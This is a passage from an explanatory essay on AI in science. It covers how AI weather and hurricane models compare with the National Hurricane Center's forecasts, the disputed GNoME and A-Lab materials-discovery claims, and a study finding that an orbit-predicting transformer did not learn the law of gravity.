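Neither of the October papers shows that a network can forecast weather more extreme than anything in its training data. A record temperature for London can be ordinary in Madrid, and a network trained on the whole globe has learned from data for both cities.

A storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 illustrates the difference. It dropped an average of 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours over a square 100 kilometers across, where the most in the training data was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 millimeters five days ahead. But the training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain. The researchers reduced the rainfall in those storms to at most 30 millimeters, left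 the data for Dubai unchanged, and trained GraphCast further on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 millimeters, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly. GraphCast's original forecast had therefore relied on heavier storms in other places rather than extrapolating from lighter ones in Dubai.

GraphCast did less well with the heaviest storms of this type anywhere. For five that brought more than 90 millimeters in 12 hours, its five-day forecasts peaked at between 30 and 60 millimeters. Storms this heavy were rare in the training data, which included some of up to 126 millimeters. Sun's team attributes part of the shortfall to the small number of examples and part to blurring, which an ensemble such as GenCast's should reduce.

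If AI ensembles also fail on weather without precedent anywhere, that would seriously limit their use as warning systems in a changing climate. It would not show that they need a model of the whole world, because HRES can simulate such weather with equations for the atmosphere alone. Wessel and colleagues suggest checking for this failure by retraining the models on data without extreme events, as Sun did with FourCastNet, or by testing them on extremes from climate simulations that have never occurred in reality.

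## Hurricane forecasting: an AI model against the National Hurricane Center

Hurricane forecasting allows an AI model to be compared with human forecasters, whereas GraphCast and GenCast were compared with other programs. While a tropical cyclone (the general term for hurricanes, typhoons and weaker tropical storms) is active in the Atlantic or the eastern Pacific, specialists at the US National Hurricane Center publish an official forecast every six hours, giving the storm's position and maximum wind at set times up to five days ahead. Google DeepMind's cyclone model produces the same kind of forecast for the same storms. In 2025, the center's first season with the model, the model predicted where storms would go more accurately than the official forecast for most lead times. It is ahead again in preliminary figures for 2026.

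### One model for track and intensity

Forecasters have usually needed different models to predict a storm's path, called its track, and its maximum sustained wind, called its intensity. Large-scale winds steer a storm, so global models predict tracks well. The processes that strengthen a storm occur near its center, at a scale that only detailed regional models can represent. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a single network, WeatherNext Cyclones, that predicts track, intensity and how far the strong winds extend.

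The engineers trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on the positions and winds of nearly 5,000 past storms, taken from IBTrACS, an archive of experts' storm records. Starting from the current state of the atmosphere, the model forecasts the storm and the world's weather together, up to 15 days ahead. One forecast takes less than a minute on an AI chip. The model produced an ensemble of 50 forecasts for each storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026.

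The network's data have a resolution of 28 kilometers. A hurricane's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around the eye, and a grid this coarse smooths them out. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* found that the gridded winds of WeatherNext 2, a closely related model, are too weak in cyclones. The storm archive probably makes up for this, because it gives the actual peak wind of each storm, so the network can learn which large-scale patterns go with which peaks.

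Results from a rival model fit this explanation. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that the European weather center's AI model showed promise on tracks in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simple climatology. A light statistical correction cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on that season's storms, so the coarse output must have contained much of the necessary information. Still, Google DeepMind calls it an open question how its own models do so well at this resolution. As with the missing butterfly effect, a network is forecasting the result of small-scale processes without representing them.

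*Operational Tropical Cyclone Forecasting with AI*, published in *Nature* by Google and its collaborators in August 2026, evaluates the model on storms from 2023 and 2024. On average, the model's three-day forecasts of track, intensity and wind extent were as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Its average track error at five days was 230 kilometers, compared with 370 for the European center's physics-based ensemble, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). The developers equate the gain with about a decade of ordinary progress. Results from live forecasts are more convincing, however, because tests on past storms give developers some room to make choices that favor their model.

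### Two seasons of scores

After each season, the center's staff go back over the data for every storm and draw up a "best track", which serves as the ground truth. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, used it to score the center and the models on the same forecasts from 2025. Here are the average track errors in nautical miles (1.85 kilometers each):

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
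|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 1 day | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 2 days | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 3 days | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 days | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 5 days | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

DeepMind's error was 18% lower than the official one at three days in the Atlantic, and 27% lower at four days in the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi and colleagues nevertheless call the model only slightly better in the Atlantic. They are comparing skill, which is the improvement over a simple baseline that knows the storm's current motion and how past storms behaved, but nothing about the present weather:

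skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For three-day forecasts in the Atlantic, the baseline's error was 293.5 nautical miles. The official forecast's skill was therefore 100 × (293.5 − 81.4) / 293.5, or about 72%, and DeepMind's was about 77%. The gap looks small on this scale because forecasters and physics-based models had already removed most of the baseline's error. The center's track errors for one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades.

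The official forecasts did better on intensity. These are the average errors in knots (1.15 miles per hour each):

| Lead time | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 1 day | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 2 days | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 3 days | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 4 days | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
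| 5 days | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's model and the National Hurricane Center's official forecast were within a knot of each other at lead times of one to four days. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better throughout. The hardest storms to predict are those that strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The center scores forecasts of these storms by dividing hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The official forecasts scored better than the models from 2023 to 2025, but DeepMind's model was not available for most of that period.

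The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific. Many of these are successive forecasts of the same storm, which tend to be right or wrong together, so one season is weak evidence about long lead times. This is why the 2026 results matter. Lowry published figures through September 6 from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Over the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific together, DeepMind had a lower track error than the official forecast and every other publicly available model. Its lead over the official forecast was as much as 30% at five days. On intensity, it roughly matched the official forecast, and the best performer was HCCA, a blend that weights several models by past performance and corrects their biases.

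These figures are preliminary, and the Atlantic contributed little to them. It had one hurricane all year, in October, while the eastern Pacific had 10, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. That should make little difference to the scores, since anyone with the forecasts and the best tracks can recalculate them.

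The National Hurricane Center's forecasters know much more about the world than the AI model encodes, including what a hurricane does to a town. The model still forecast hurricane tracks more accurately because it was better at predicting the atmosphere.

### What the comparison measures

The specialists see DeepMind's forecast before they publish their own, so they could have tied with it by copying it. They had little reason to do that in 2025, since new hurricane models usually take years to refine. Instead, they combined it with other evidence, and their tracks were less accurate on average. The difference in track error is therefore between the model and people who had already seen its forecast.

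The official forecasts might well have been worse without the model. In the eastern Pacific, the center's track errors in 2025 were the lowest on record at every lead time from one to five days. This may be partly due to the AI, but Cangialosi and colleagues also note that the storms were somewhat easier to predict than usual.

Human analysis also contributes to the model's score, probably most at the shortest lead times. The center has to publish before the newest runs of most global models are ready, so it takes an earlier run and shifts it to match the storm's current position and intensity. Specialists determine that position and intensity from satellite images and, where available, aircraft measurements. DeepMind's scored forecasts, known as GDMI, go through this adjustment.

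The center also deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. A model's track can swing one way and then back again as new runs come in, and officials cannot start an evacuation, cancel it and start again. If a model's track shifts 60 miles east, the center's specialists might move theirs 20 miles and wait for the next run. If the shift is real, the official forecast is less accurate in the meantime. Part of DeepMind's lead may come from this policy, but nobody has measured how much. The center compared its Atlantic forecasts from 2023 to 2025 with those of five models and blends, which did not include DeepMind's model. The official forecasts changed less between updates than any of the five, including one blend that was just as accurate.

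DeepMind's model showed this weakness during Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii's westernmost islands in September 2026. Its early forecasts shifted far more erratically from run to run than the official ones. Yet its average track error for the storm, the usual measure of accuracy, was substantially lower than that of the official forecast or any other model. That average doesn't reflect the trouble the shifts would have caused a planner in Hawaii who acted on each new run.

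### Hurricane Isaias

AI and physics-based models gave different forecasts for Isaias, the Atlantic's only hurricane of 2026. DeepMind's model had indicated a week ahead that a cyclone could form, according to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). As Isaias developed in the Gulf, the physics-based models forecast a weaker, slower storm that would come ashore in Louisiana or Mississippi, while the AI models forecast a stronger, faster one that would hit Alabama or the Florida Panhandle.

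On the morning of October 7, the National Hurricane Center moved its official track east, though not as far east as DeepMind's model and HCCA. It also issued the first coastal watches, because the more easterly forecasts had the storm arriving sooner and stronger. The center's *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026) from early on October 8 notes that the physics-based models were still farther west than the AI ones, and explains that the forecasters were leaning on DeepMind and HCCA, "our best performing track guidance this year".

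Isaias made landfall near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on the evening of October 9 as a category 2 hurricane, with winds of 105 miles per hour, down from a peak of 120. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a preliminary comparison of forecasts by HurriLab, a weather technology company. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours and came closest to the correct location. The European and American physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least 24 hours late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. The AI ensembles from the same two agencies fell in between. HurriLab's founder, Wallace Hogsett, is another co-author of the *Nature* paper, but the physics-based models' errors were large enough to see without his analysis.

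Michael Brennan, the center's director, said that the official forecast had predicted the storm's intensity better than DeepMind's model had (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*).

Isaias is a good example of specialists choosing between models, since a forecast that followed the physics-based ones would have directed attention to the wrong stretch of coast. But the specialists gave a simple reason for their choice, that two sources had done best that year, and HCCA already weights models by past performance automatically. If judging between models mostly means knowing their records, it is one of the easier parts of the job to automate. Recognizing a storm for which the usual favorite is likely to be wrong would take more expertise.

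### The rest of the center's work

To forecast a hurricane, forecasters first have to measure the storm and interpret the measurements. Shortly before Isaias was upgraded to a hurricane, an instrument dropped from an Air Force plane measured winds averaging 76 knots in the lowest 150 meters. Radar on a second plane then showed winds of up to 80 knots at 500 meters, and that the storm leaned northward with height, though less than the day before. The forecasters estimated from these readings that the sustained surface wind was 70 knots. They also concluded that the storm was being steered by high pressure building west from the Bahamas and a trough of low pressure near the northern Gulf coast, which together would turn it north.

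Besides a storm's track and intensity, the center forecasts how far winds of different strengths will extend in each direction. It also issues outlooks in which forecasters judge the chance, to the nearest 10%, that an area of disturbed weather will become a cyclone within two or seven days. For a storm that threatens land, it publishes wind probabilities, the earliest reasonable arrival time of damaging winds, and key messages in English and Spanish. It issues watches about 48 hours before it expects a dangerous storm surge or tropical-storm-force winds, and warnings about 36 hours before. Its staff also brief emergency managers, the officials who plan evacuations and open shelters.

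Dan Brown, the center's operations chief, told AFP (via eNCA) that the specialist "becomes more important than ever". He said that an individual model's forecasts can change wildly between runs, so specialists need experience to decide which models best capture a storm. He added that an algorithm does not use live aircraft and satellite data to determine the storm's current structure. Brennan, speaking to Meszaros, stressed continuity and turning a forecast of the storm into a forecast of its hazards, which is what the public needs. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy is uncomfortable relying on a model when he cannot tell why it gets the right answer.

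Forecasters have an interest in finding that forecasters are needed, and some of these tasks look harder to automate than others. Aardvark Weather has shown that a network can forecast from raw observations, so people may not be needed to analyze live data. They may not be needed for continuity either, since a program could easily limit how far the official track moves at each update. Deciding how much accuracy to give up for a steadier forecast is harder to automate, because it depends on how emergency managers and the public react when the forecast changes.

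### Quality and value

In a 1993 essay, the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished the quality of forecasts, or how closely they match what happens, from their value, the benefit people get from using them to make decisions. The center's error tables measure quality, so a 50-mile miss counts the same whether the forecast and actual landfalls are both on empty coast or in two different cities.

In the simplest model of a forecast's value, which Price's team used for GenCast, protecting against an event is worthwhile when its probability p exceeds C/L. Someone who protects pays C whether or not the event happens, while someone who doesn't loses L if it happens, or pL on average.

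Suppose that the forecast gives a coastal town a 15% chance of hurricane-force winds. A boat-rental firm and a hospital both have to decide what to do. (The figures are invented.)

| | Boat-rental firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Protective step | Haul the boats out | Move the patients inland |
| Cost, C | $20,000 | $1 million |
| Preventable loss, L | $80,000 | $20 million |
| Threshold, C/L | 25% | 5% |
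| Average loss without protection, at 15% | $12,000 | $3 million |
| Better choice | Leave the boats | Move the patients |

The two users should respond to the same forecast in opposite ways. Suppose a more accurate model puts the chance at 10%. Neither user will act differently, so the improvement is worth nothing to them. If the model instead puts the chance at 4%, the hospital should stay put, which saves it $200,000 on average (the $1 million cost of moving, less 4% of $20 million).

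To estimate C and L, the hospital has to know whether its generators are above the likely flood level, how many patients could die on the road, which other hospitals have beds, and whether the highway will be jammed. It also has to decide how to weigh deaths against money, and measurement can't settle that. If moving everyone takes two days, a good forecast one day ahead comes too late. An extra day of accuracy could therefore be very useful to this hospital but make no difference to a shopkeeper who needs an hour to put up shutters.

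Researchers who measure the value of a forecast therefore have to leave the user's ratio open. They calculate

value = (E₀ − E) / (E₀ − E*)

where E is the user's average expense with the forecast, E₀ is the expense with only long-term averages to go on, and E* is the expense with perfect foresight. They repeat this for many values of C/L. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* applied the method to cyclone tracks. WeatherNext 2 was worth more than GenCast for almost every ratio at which either model was useful. The largest gains were at long lead times and for users with low ratios, like the hospital.

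Such users need reliable probabilities for unlikely events, and larger ensembles help provide them. If a disaster has a 1% chance, an ensemble of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), even if the model is perfect, while an ensemble of 1,000 will almost never miss it.

The center's specialists do not know the hospital's costs either. They give everyone the same warnings and leave local officials, hospitals and households to decide what to do. A person can therefore be an excellent hurricane forecaster without knowing all of this, although protecting a town from a hurricane depends on someone knowing each part.

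## GNoME and the A-Lab: predicting and making new materials

In materials science, a good score has been much less likely to mean a useful result than in weather forecasting, where a more accurate hurricane track is nearly always useful to somebody. Batteries, solar cells and computer chips depend on inorganic crystals, solids in which metals and other elements repeat in a regular pattern, and finding a new one can take months of laboratory work. Merchant and Cubuk (2023), in *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, announced that Google DeepMind's GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) had found 2.2 million new crystals. According to 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, the company called this nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. Chemists who looked through the list were much less impressed.

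### Stability and the convex hull

GNoME looks for stable crystals. In this field, a compound is stable if no mixture of other substances with the same atoms has a lower energy. If such a mixture exists, the compound could release energy by turning into it.

Take two elements, A and B, and set the energy of each pure element to zero. Suppose that chemists already know the compound AB, with an energy of −1.00 electronvolts (eV) per atom, and that somebody proposes A₃B. Its four atoms could also form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A. The average energy of that mixture is

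[2 × (−1.00) + 2 × 0] / 4 = −0.50 eV per atom

If A₃B has an energy of −0.56, it is 60 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom below the mixture, so it is stable. At −0.45 it would be 50 meV above the mixture and could decay. On a graph of energy against composition, a line called the convex hull runs along the bottom of all the points, with the stable substances at its corners. A compound's distance above this line measures how unstable it is.

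Each discovery can move the hull. Suppose that A₂B has an energy of −0.690 eV per atom:

| Competing mixture | Energy per atom | Position of A₂B |
|---|---|---|
| AB and pure A | −0.667 eV | 23 meV below: stable |
| AB and the new A₃B | −0.707 eV | 17 meV above: unstable |

A crystal counts as stable only relative to other known crystals, so finding A₃B can show that A₂B is unstable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports that GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to previously known materials, but only 381,000 remained stable once the new structures were compared with one another. That is still about eight times the 48,000 stable crystals known from all other work.

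### Six rounds of prediction and checking

GNoME gets most of its candidates by altering known crystals. A program swaps elements for similar ones, or replaces only some of an element's atoms, which produces arrangements that a full swap would miss. These changes produced more than a billion candidates. Another program proposes chemical formulas without structures, then generates 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising one.

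A graph network, the same type GraphCast uses, estimates the energy of each candidate crystal. Its nodes are atoms, with links between those less than 4 ångströms apart, and its last layer combines the nodes' numbers into a single energy for the crystal.

The team checked the promising candidates with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation of the energy of a crystal's electrons. DFT is much slower than the network, so the team used the network to filter out unpromising candidates first. The DFT results, including those that contradicted the network's predictions, became training data for the next round. These failed predictions are useful because a network of this kind needs a balance of stable and high-energy structures in its training data, as Pandey, Qu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Predicting energy and stability of known and hypothetical crystals*.

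At first, DFT confirmed fewer than 6% of the structures the network predicted to be stable, but after six rounds it confirmed more than 80%. For candidates proposed as formulas, the rate rose from under 3% to 33%, compared with 1% in earlier work. The network's average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. It was also accurate for crystals with five or more elements, although its training data included none with more than four.

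While the project was under way, experimenters elsewhere made 736 crystals that matched GNoME structures, which is some evidence for the predictions. That is about 0.2% of the 381,000 structures, but it is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. Merchant and colleagues also recalculated a sample of the simpler compounds with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% were still stable.

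### A robot chemist

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, was built to close the gap between predicting compounds and making them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its attempts to make 57 compounds. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystals, and the team cross-checked their stability against Google DeepMind's data. All were on the hull or within 10 meV of it. People had already ruled out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements and compounds that would react with air, and had chosen targets with easily available ingredients.

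For each target, a program trained on 33,343 published procedures looks for similar known materials and suggests the same kinds of ingredients. Another program suggests a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them for four hours, grind the product and measure how it scatters X-rays. Neural networks then identify the compounds in the sample. If the target makes up less than half of the sample, the system tries another recipe.

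The A-Lab draws on the same kind of energy calculation as the hull when it chooses a recipe. Its first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉ formed two intermediate compounds that would release only 8 meV per atom by turning into the target, so the reaction stalled. The A-Lab then found a route through a different intermediate that would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

In 17 days the A-Lab tried 353 recipes and, by the team's current count, made 36 of the 57 targets. Four results were inconclusive and 17 targets failed, 11 of them because a reaction was too slow. In other cases an ingredient evaporated, the sample melted and didn't crystallize, or the original DFT calculation was probably wrong. A target's calculated stability had no clear relation to whether the A-Lab could make it. A relation would be harder to see because all the targets had been chosen for being stable or nearly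 so, but chemists using GNoME's list would also be choosing among such materials.

### Whether the products were new

The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, and two more after people reground and reheated samples. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalyzed the published data and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

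Much of the dispute is about how to read X-ray patterns. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged. Researchers adjust a model of the crystal until its calculated peaks match the measured ones, but a decent match does not rule out a different crystal with similar peaks. Leeman and colleagues therefore asked whether known compounds could explain each pattern equally well. They found at least one of these problems in 35 of the 36 results that the paper had classed as full successes:

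| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model fits the data too poorly to identify the compound | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| The predicted atoms are ordered, but a disordered version is known and nothing shows order in the sample | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

Each element in an ordered crystal has its own set of positions, while in a disordered crystal two elements share a set more or less at random, as when potassium replaces some of the sodium in table salt. Disorder is common in real crystals but hard to simulate, so the databases contain ordered versions.

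Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates the problem. The predicted crystal has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak near 21 degrees. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak. It did have a repeating distance of 4.203 ångströms, between the 4.214 of magnesium oxide and the 4.172 of nickel oxide. In mixtures of the two, this distance changes in proportion to the composition, so the share of nickel is about

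(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

That is close to the one in four the formula requires. The laboratory had combined the right ingredients in the right proportions, but the product was a disordered mixture that chemists had studied for years. Five other products were related to Naples Yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt, and chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

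Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, answered early criticism in December 2023 by posting more data that he said confirmed the results. He agreed that a person could analyze the samples better, but said the aim was to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve" (Chemistry World, 2024).

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalyzed the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and finding four inconclusive. They dropped the word "novel" from the paper's title and acknowledged in the text that many of the targets or close relatives had been reported earlier.

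In the correction, the team concedes the point about novelty but not the broader charge of misidentification. The two sides still disagree partly because the team counts a disordered version of a target as a success, while its critics regard it as a different, known material. Even on the team's account, the A-Lab showed that robots can work out how to make compounds for which they have no recipe, but not that the predictions had led to new materials.

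### Novelty and usefulness

Disorder is also a problem in GNoME's much longer list. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, proposed that a predicted material should be new, possible to make, and useful. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that met all three conditions.

They picked ten entries at random from the 384,870 in GNoME's database of stable structures and traced every one to a known structure. Usually the GNoME version differed in having very similar elements in separate positions. In TbSmSeO₂, for example, terbium and samarium occupy separate positions, but they have the same charge and nearly the same size, so in a real sample they would almost certainly mix.

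The reason is entropy. Heat favors disorder, but GNoME's calculations describe crystals at absolute zero, where that effect vanishes. When two elements mix evenly at random, the reduction in free energy, which determines stability at a given temperature, is

kT × ln 2

per mixed atom, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0862 meV per degree. At 1,000 °C, this is about 76 meV. Two of the five atoms in TbSmSeO₂ can mix, so disorder is worth about 30 meV per atom of the whole compound. That is nearly three times GNoME's average error. Further improving the network's accuracy would therefore not have fixed the problem, because the number it was learning to predict left out a larger effect.

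GNoME's method of generating candidates may have made this worse. About 61% of the 381,000 stable crystals trace back to a step in which the program replaced only some of an element's atoms. This step is good at finding real ordered compounds, but it also readily produces ordered copies of disordered ones.

Other entries are implausible or impractical. TbSmF₃₀ has so much fluorine that its structure contains separate fluorine molecules, which Cheetham and Seshadri consider highly unlikely at normal pressure. More than 41,000 entries, or about 11%, contain one of six radioactive elements. One of these is actinium, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of it.

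Merchant and colleagues picked out 528 promising lithium conductors, which could replace the flammable liquid in batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri called them encouraging but noted that they contain elements such as iodine and tellurium, which let lithium move easily but usually make a material break down at the voltages a battery needs. They count a compound as a material only when it has a use, so in their terms GNoME had produced a list of proposed compounds.

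They did not reject the approach. They found the overall compositions credible and expected the list to contain some real novelties, though they had "yet to find any strikingly novel compounds". Silicon Republic reported that Google DeepMind stood by all the paper's claims. Two years after publication, critics called for the paper's retraction, saying that many of its supposedly new crystals were duplicates, according to *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases*.

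### Materials prediction in 2026

Later systems aim more directly at what engineers want. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals to meet requested specifications, which its developers told Nature is much more efficient than producing millions of candidates and searching through them. But this does not remove the problem of disorder. Juelsholt (2025) points out in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that when chemists made MatterGen's showpiece compound, TaCr₂O₆, tantalum and chromium shared the same positions in the crystal.

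General-purpose AI models can now do this kind of search too. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* tested whether seven of them could find computer chip materials that insulate electrically but conduct heat well. According to calculations, all seven found new candidates, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged four per run. Only one of all the models' candidates had a plausible recipe. Discovered Materials is trying to make the candidates in its laboratory.

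Progress has been clearer where a laboratory can measure the desired property directly. PoLARIS, an AI-guided laboratory, searches for recipes for tiny light-emitting crystals. It found brighter lead-free ones in 12 hours, according to StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours*. Because the laboratory made the crystals and measured their brightness, there was no doubt that the material could exist.

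Investors expect much more from the field than it has produced so far, which is mostly predictions and laboratory samples rather than products. 字母榜's *贝索斯用AI寻找下一块硅* (2026) reports that CuspAI, a British company that uses AI to design materials, raised $450 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2.6 billion, with Jeff Bezos among its backers. The review *From prediction to realization* still describes the gap between the millions of structures predicted and the several hundred made as the central challenge.

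### Why energy was a weaker stand-in than coordinates

AlphaFold 2 and GNoME both did very well on their main tests. Structural biologists could use AlphaFold's coordinates directly, but chemists rarely want only the energies that GNoME predicts. They want a useful substance that they can make, and low energy is only one of the conditions for that.

CASP compared AlphaFold's structures with laboratory measurements, whereas GNoME's hit rate measured how often its predictions agreed with DFT. Wherever DFT was wrong about real crystals, the network could be wrong too and still score well.

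AlphaFold 2 also worked mostly on proteins that natural selection had already tested, whereas GNoME had to generate new candidates. Searching a billion candidates for the lowest energies tends to select the ones whose energies the calculation underestimates. Even if such errors are rare, they can make up a large share of the apparent discoveries.

Much of what GNoME lacked was still chemistry that a narrow system could learn, such as which elements tend to mix, how fast solids react, and which recipes work. But whether a compound is new depends on what people have already made and published. Its usefulness depends on still more, including the price of its ingredients, the other parts of any device that uses it, and what the device's buyers already have.

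## An orbit predictor that did not learn the law of gravity

Nobody can write down the full rules by which proteins fold, so researchers can only test indirectly what a network has learned about them. Tests of AlphaFold 2 and the weather networks gave mixed results. The rules for a planet orbiting a sun fit on one line, so researchers can check directly whether a network that predicts orbits has learned them.

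In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with his law of gravity:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling objects and the tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not. An accurate orbit predictor could resemble either man.

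### Predicting positions, then forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions at regular intervals and trained a 109-million-weight transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position in each series. On solar systems it had not seen, the network accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast in which the planets stayed put, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

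The team then trained the network further to output the force on a planet instead of its next position. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

To see what law the predictions followed, if any, the researchers repeated the exercise with the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of the predictions, which they called galaxies:

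| Sample | Best formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't even contain the distance. I wouldn't read them as laws the network had learned, because a formula search always returns a formula, even for numbers that follow no simple rule. But the search did recover Newton's law from all five samples when the team replaced the network with a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

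### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one quantity, and a network might have learned Newtonian mechanics in a form that doesn't help with forces. Vafa and colleagues therefore devised a more general test. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way rather than another. A system that has learned Newtonian mechanics should fill them using the planet's state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine how it will move. The test, called an inductive-bias probe, has five steps:

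1. Invent a random quantity that depends only on the state, and calculate it for 100 examples.
2. Train a copy of the network on those examples.
3. Have the copy predict the quantity for a fixed set of new orbits.
4. Repeat this with 100 different invented quantities.
5. For each pair of new orbits, measure how similar the predictions are across all 100 copies, and compare this with the results of a program that receives the true state.

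If two planets reach nearly the same state along different paths, any smooth function of the state has nearly the same value for both. The copies should therefore give the two planets matching predictions, such as 3 and 3 for one quantity and −1 and −1 for the next. If they give 3 and 7, then −1 and 4, the network is sorting orbits by something other than their state. The probe doesn't score the predictions for accuracy, because many reasonable functions fit the same 100 examples.

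The orbit network did badly. It often gave different predictions for orbits in similar states and similar predictions for orbits in very different ones.

The team also tested networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The networks' top choice was a legal move more than 99% of the time, but they had only a weak tendency to treat games with the same arrangement of pieces alike. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. It had learned enough about the board to find the legal moves, which was all its original training had rewarded.

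The Othello results are also a reason to be cautious about the probe. The transformer trained on Othello scored no better on it than an untrained copy. Yet after both were trained to judge which color had more pieces, the Othello-trained transformer was right 96% of the time and the other 75%. The original training must have taught it something useful about the board that the probe did not detect. Across different types of network, though, higher probe scores went with better performance on new tasks.

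### Whether the experiment was fair

One objection is that the network's input contained almost no information about the planet's mass. In Newton's formula, the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but its path around a much heavier sun is almost the same whatever it weighs. The program used for comparison received the mass directly.

Vafa's team had partly allowed for this. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. In the larger test, they supplied two true forces from every system, enough to work out the rest from the distances alone. They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses. The formula search then returned m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong but at least decreases with distance.

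A more serious objection is that the network received positions in a form that didn't show which ones were close together. The team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with an unrelated set of random numbers for each bin, so nothing in the input indicated that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained network had learned only a rough map of space. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from its numbers had an R² of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that can't measure distance accurately is unlikely to learn the law.

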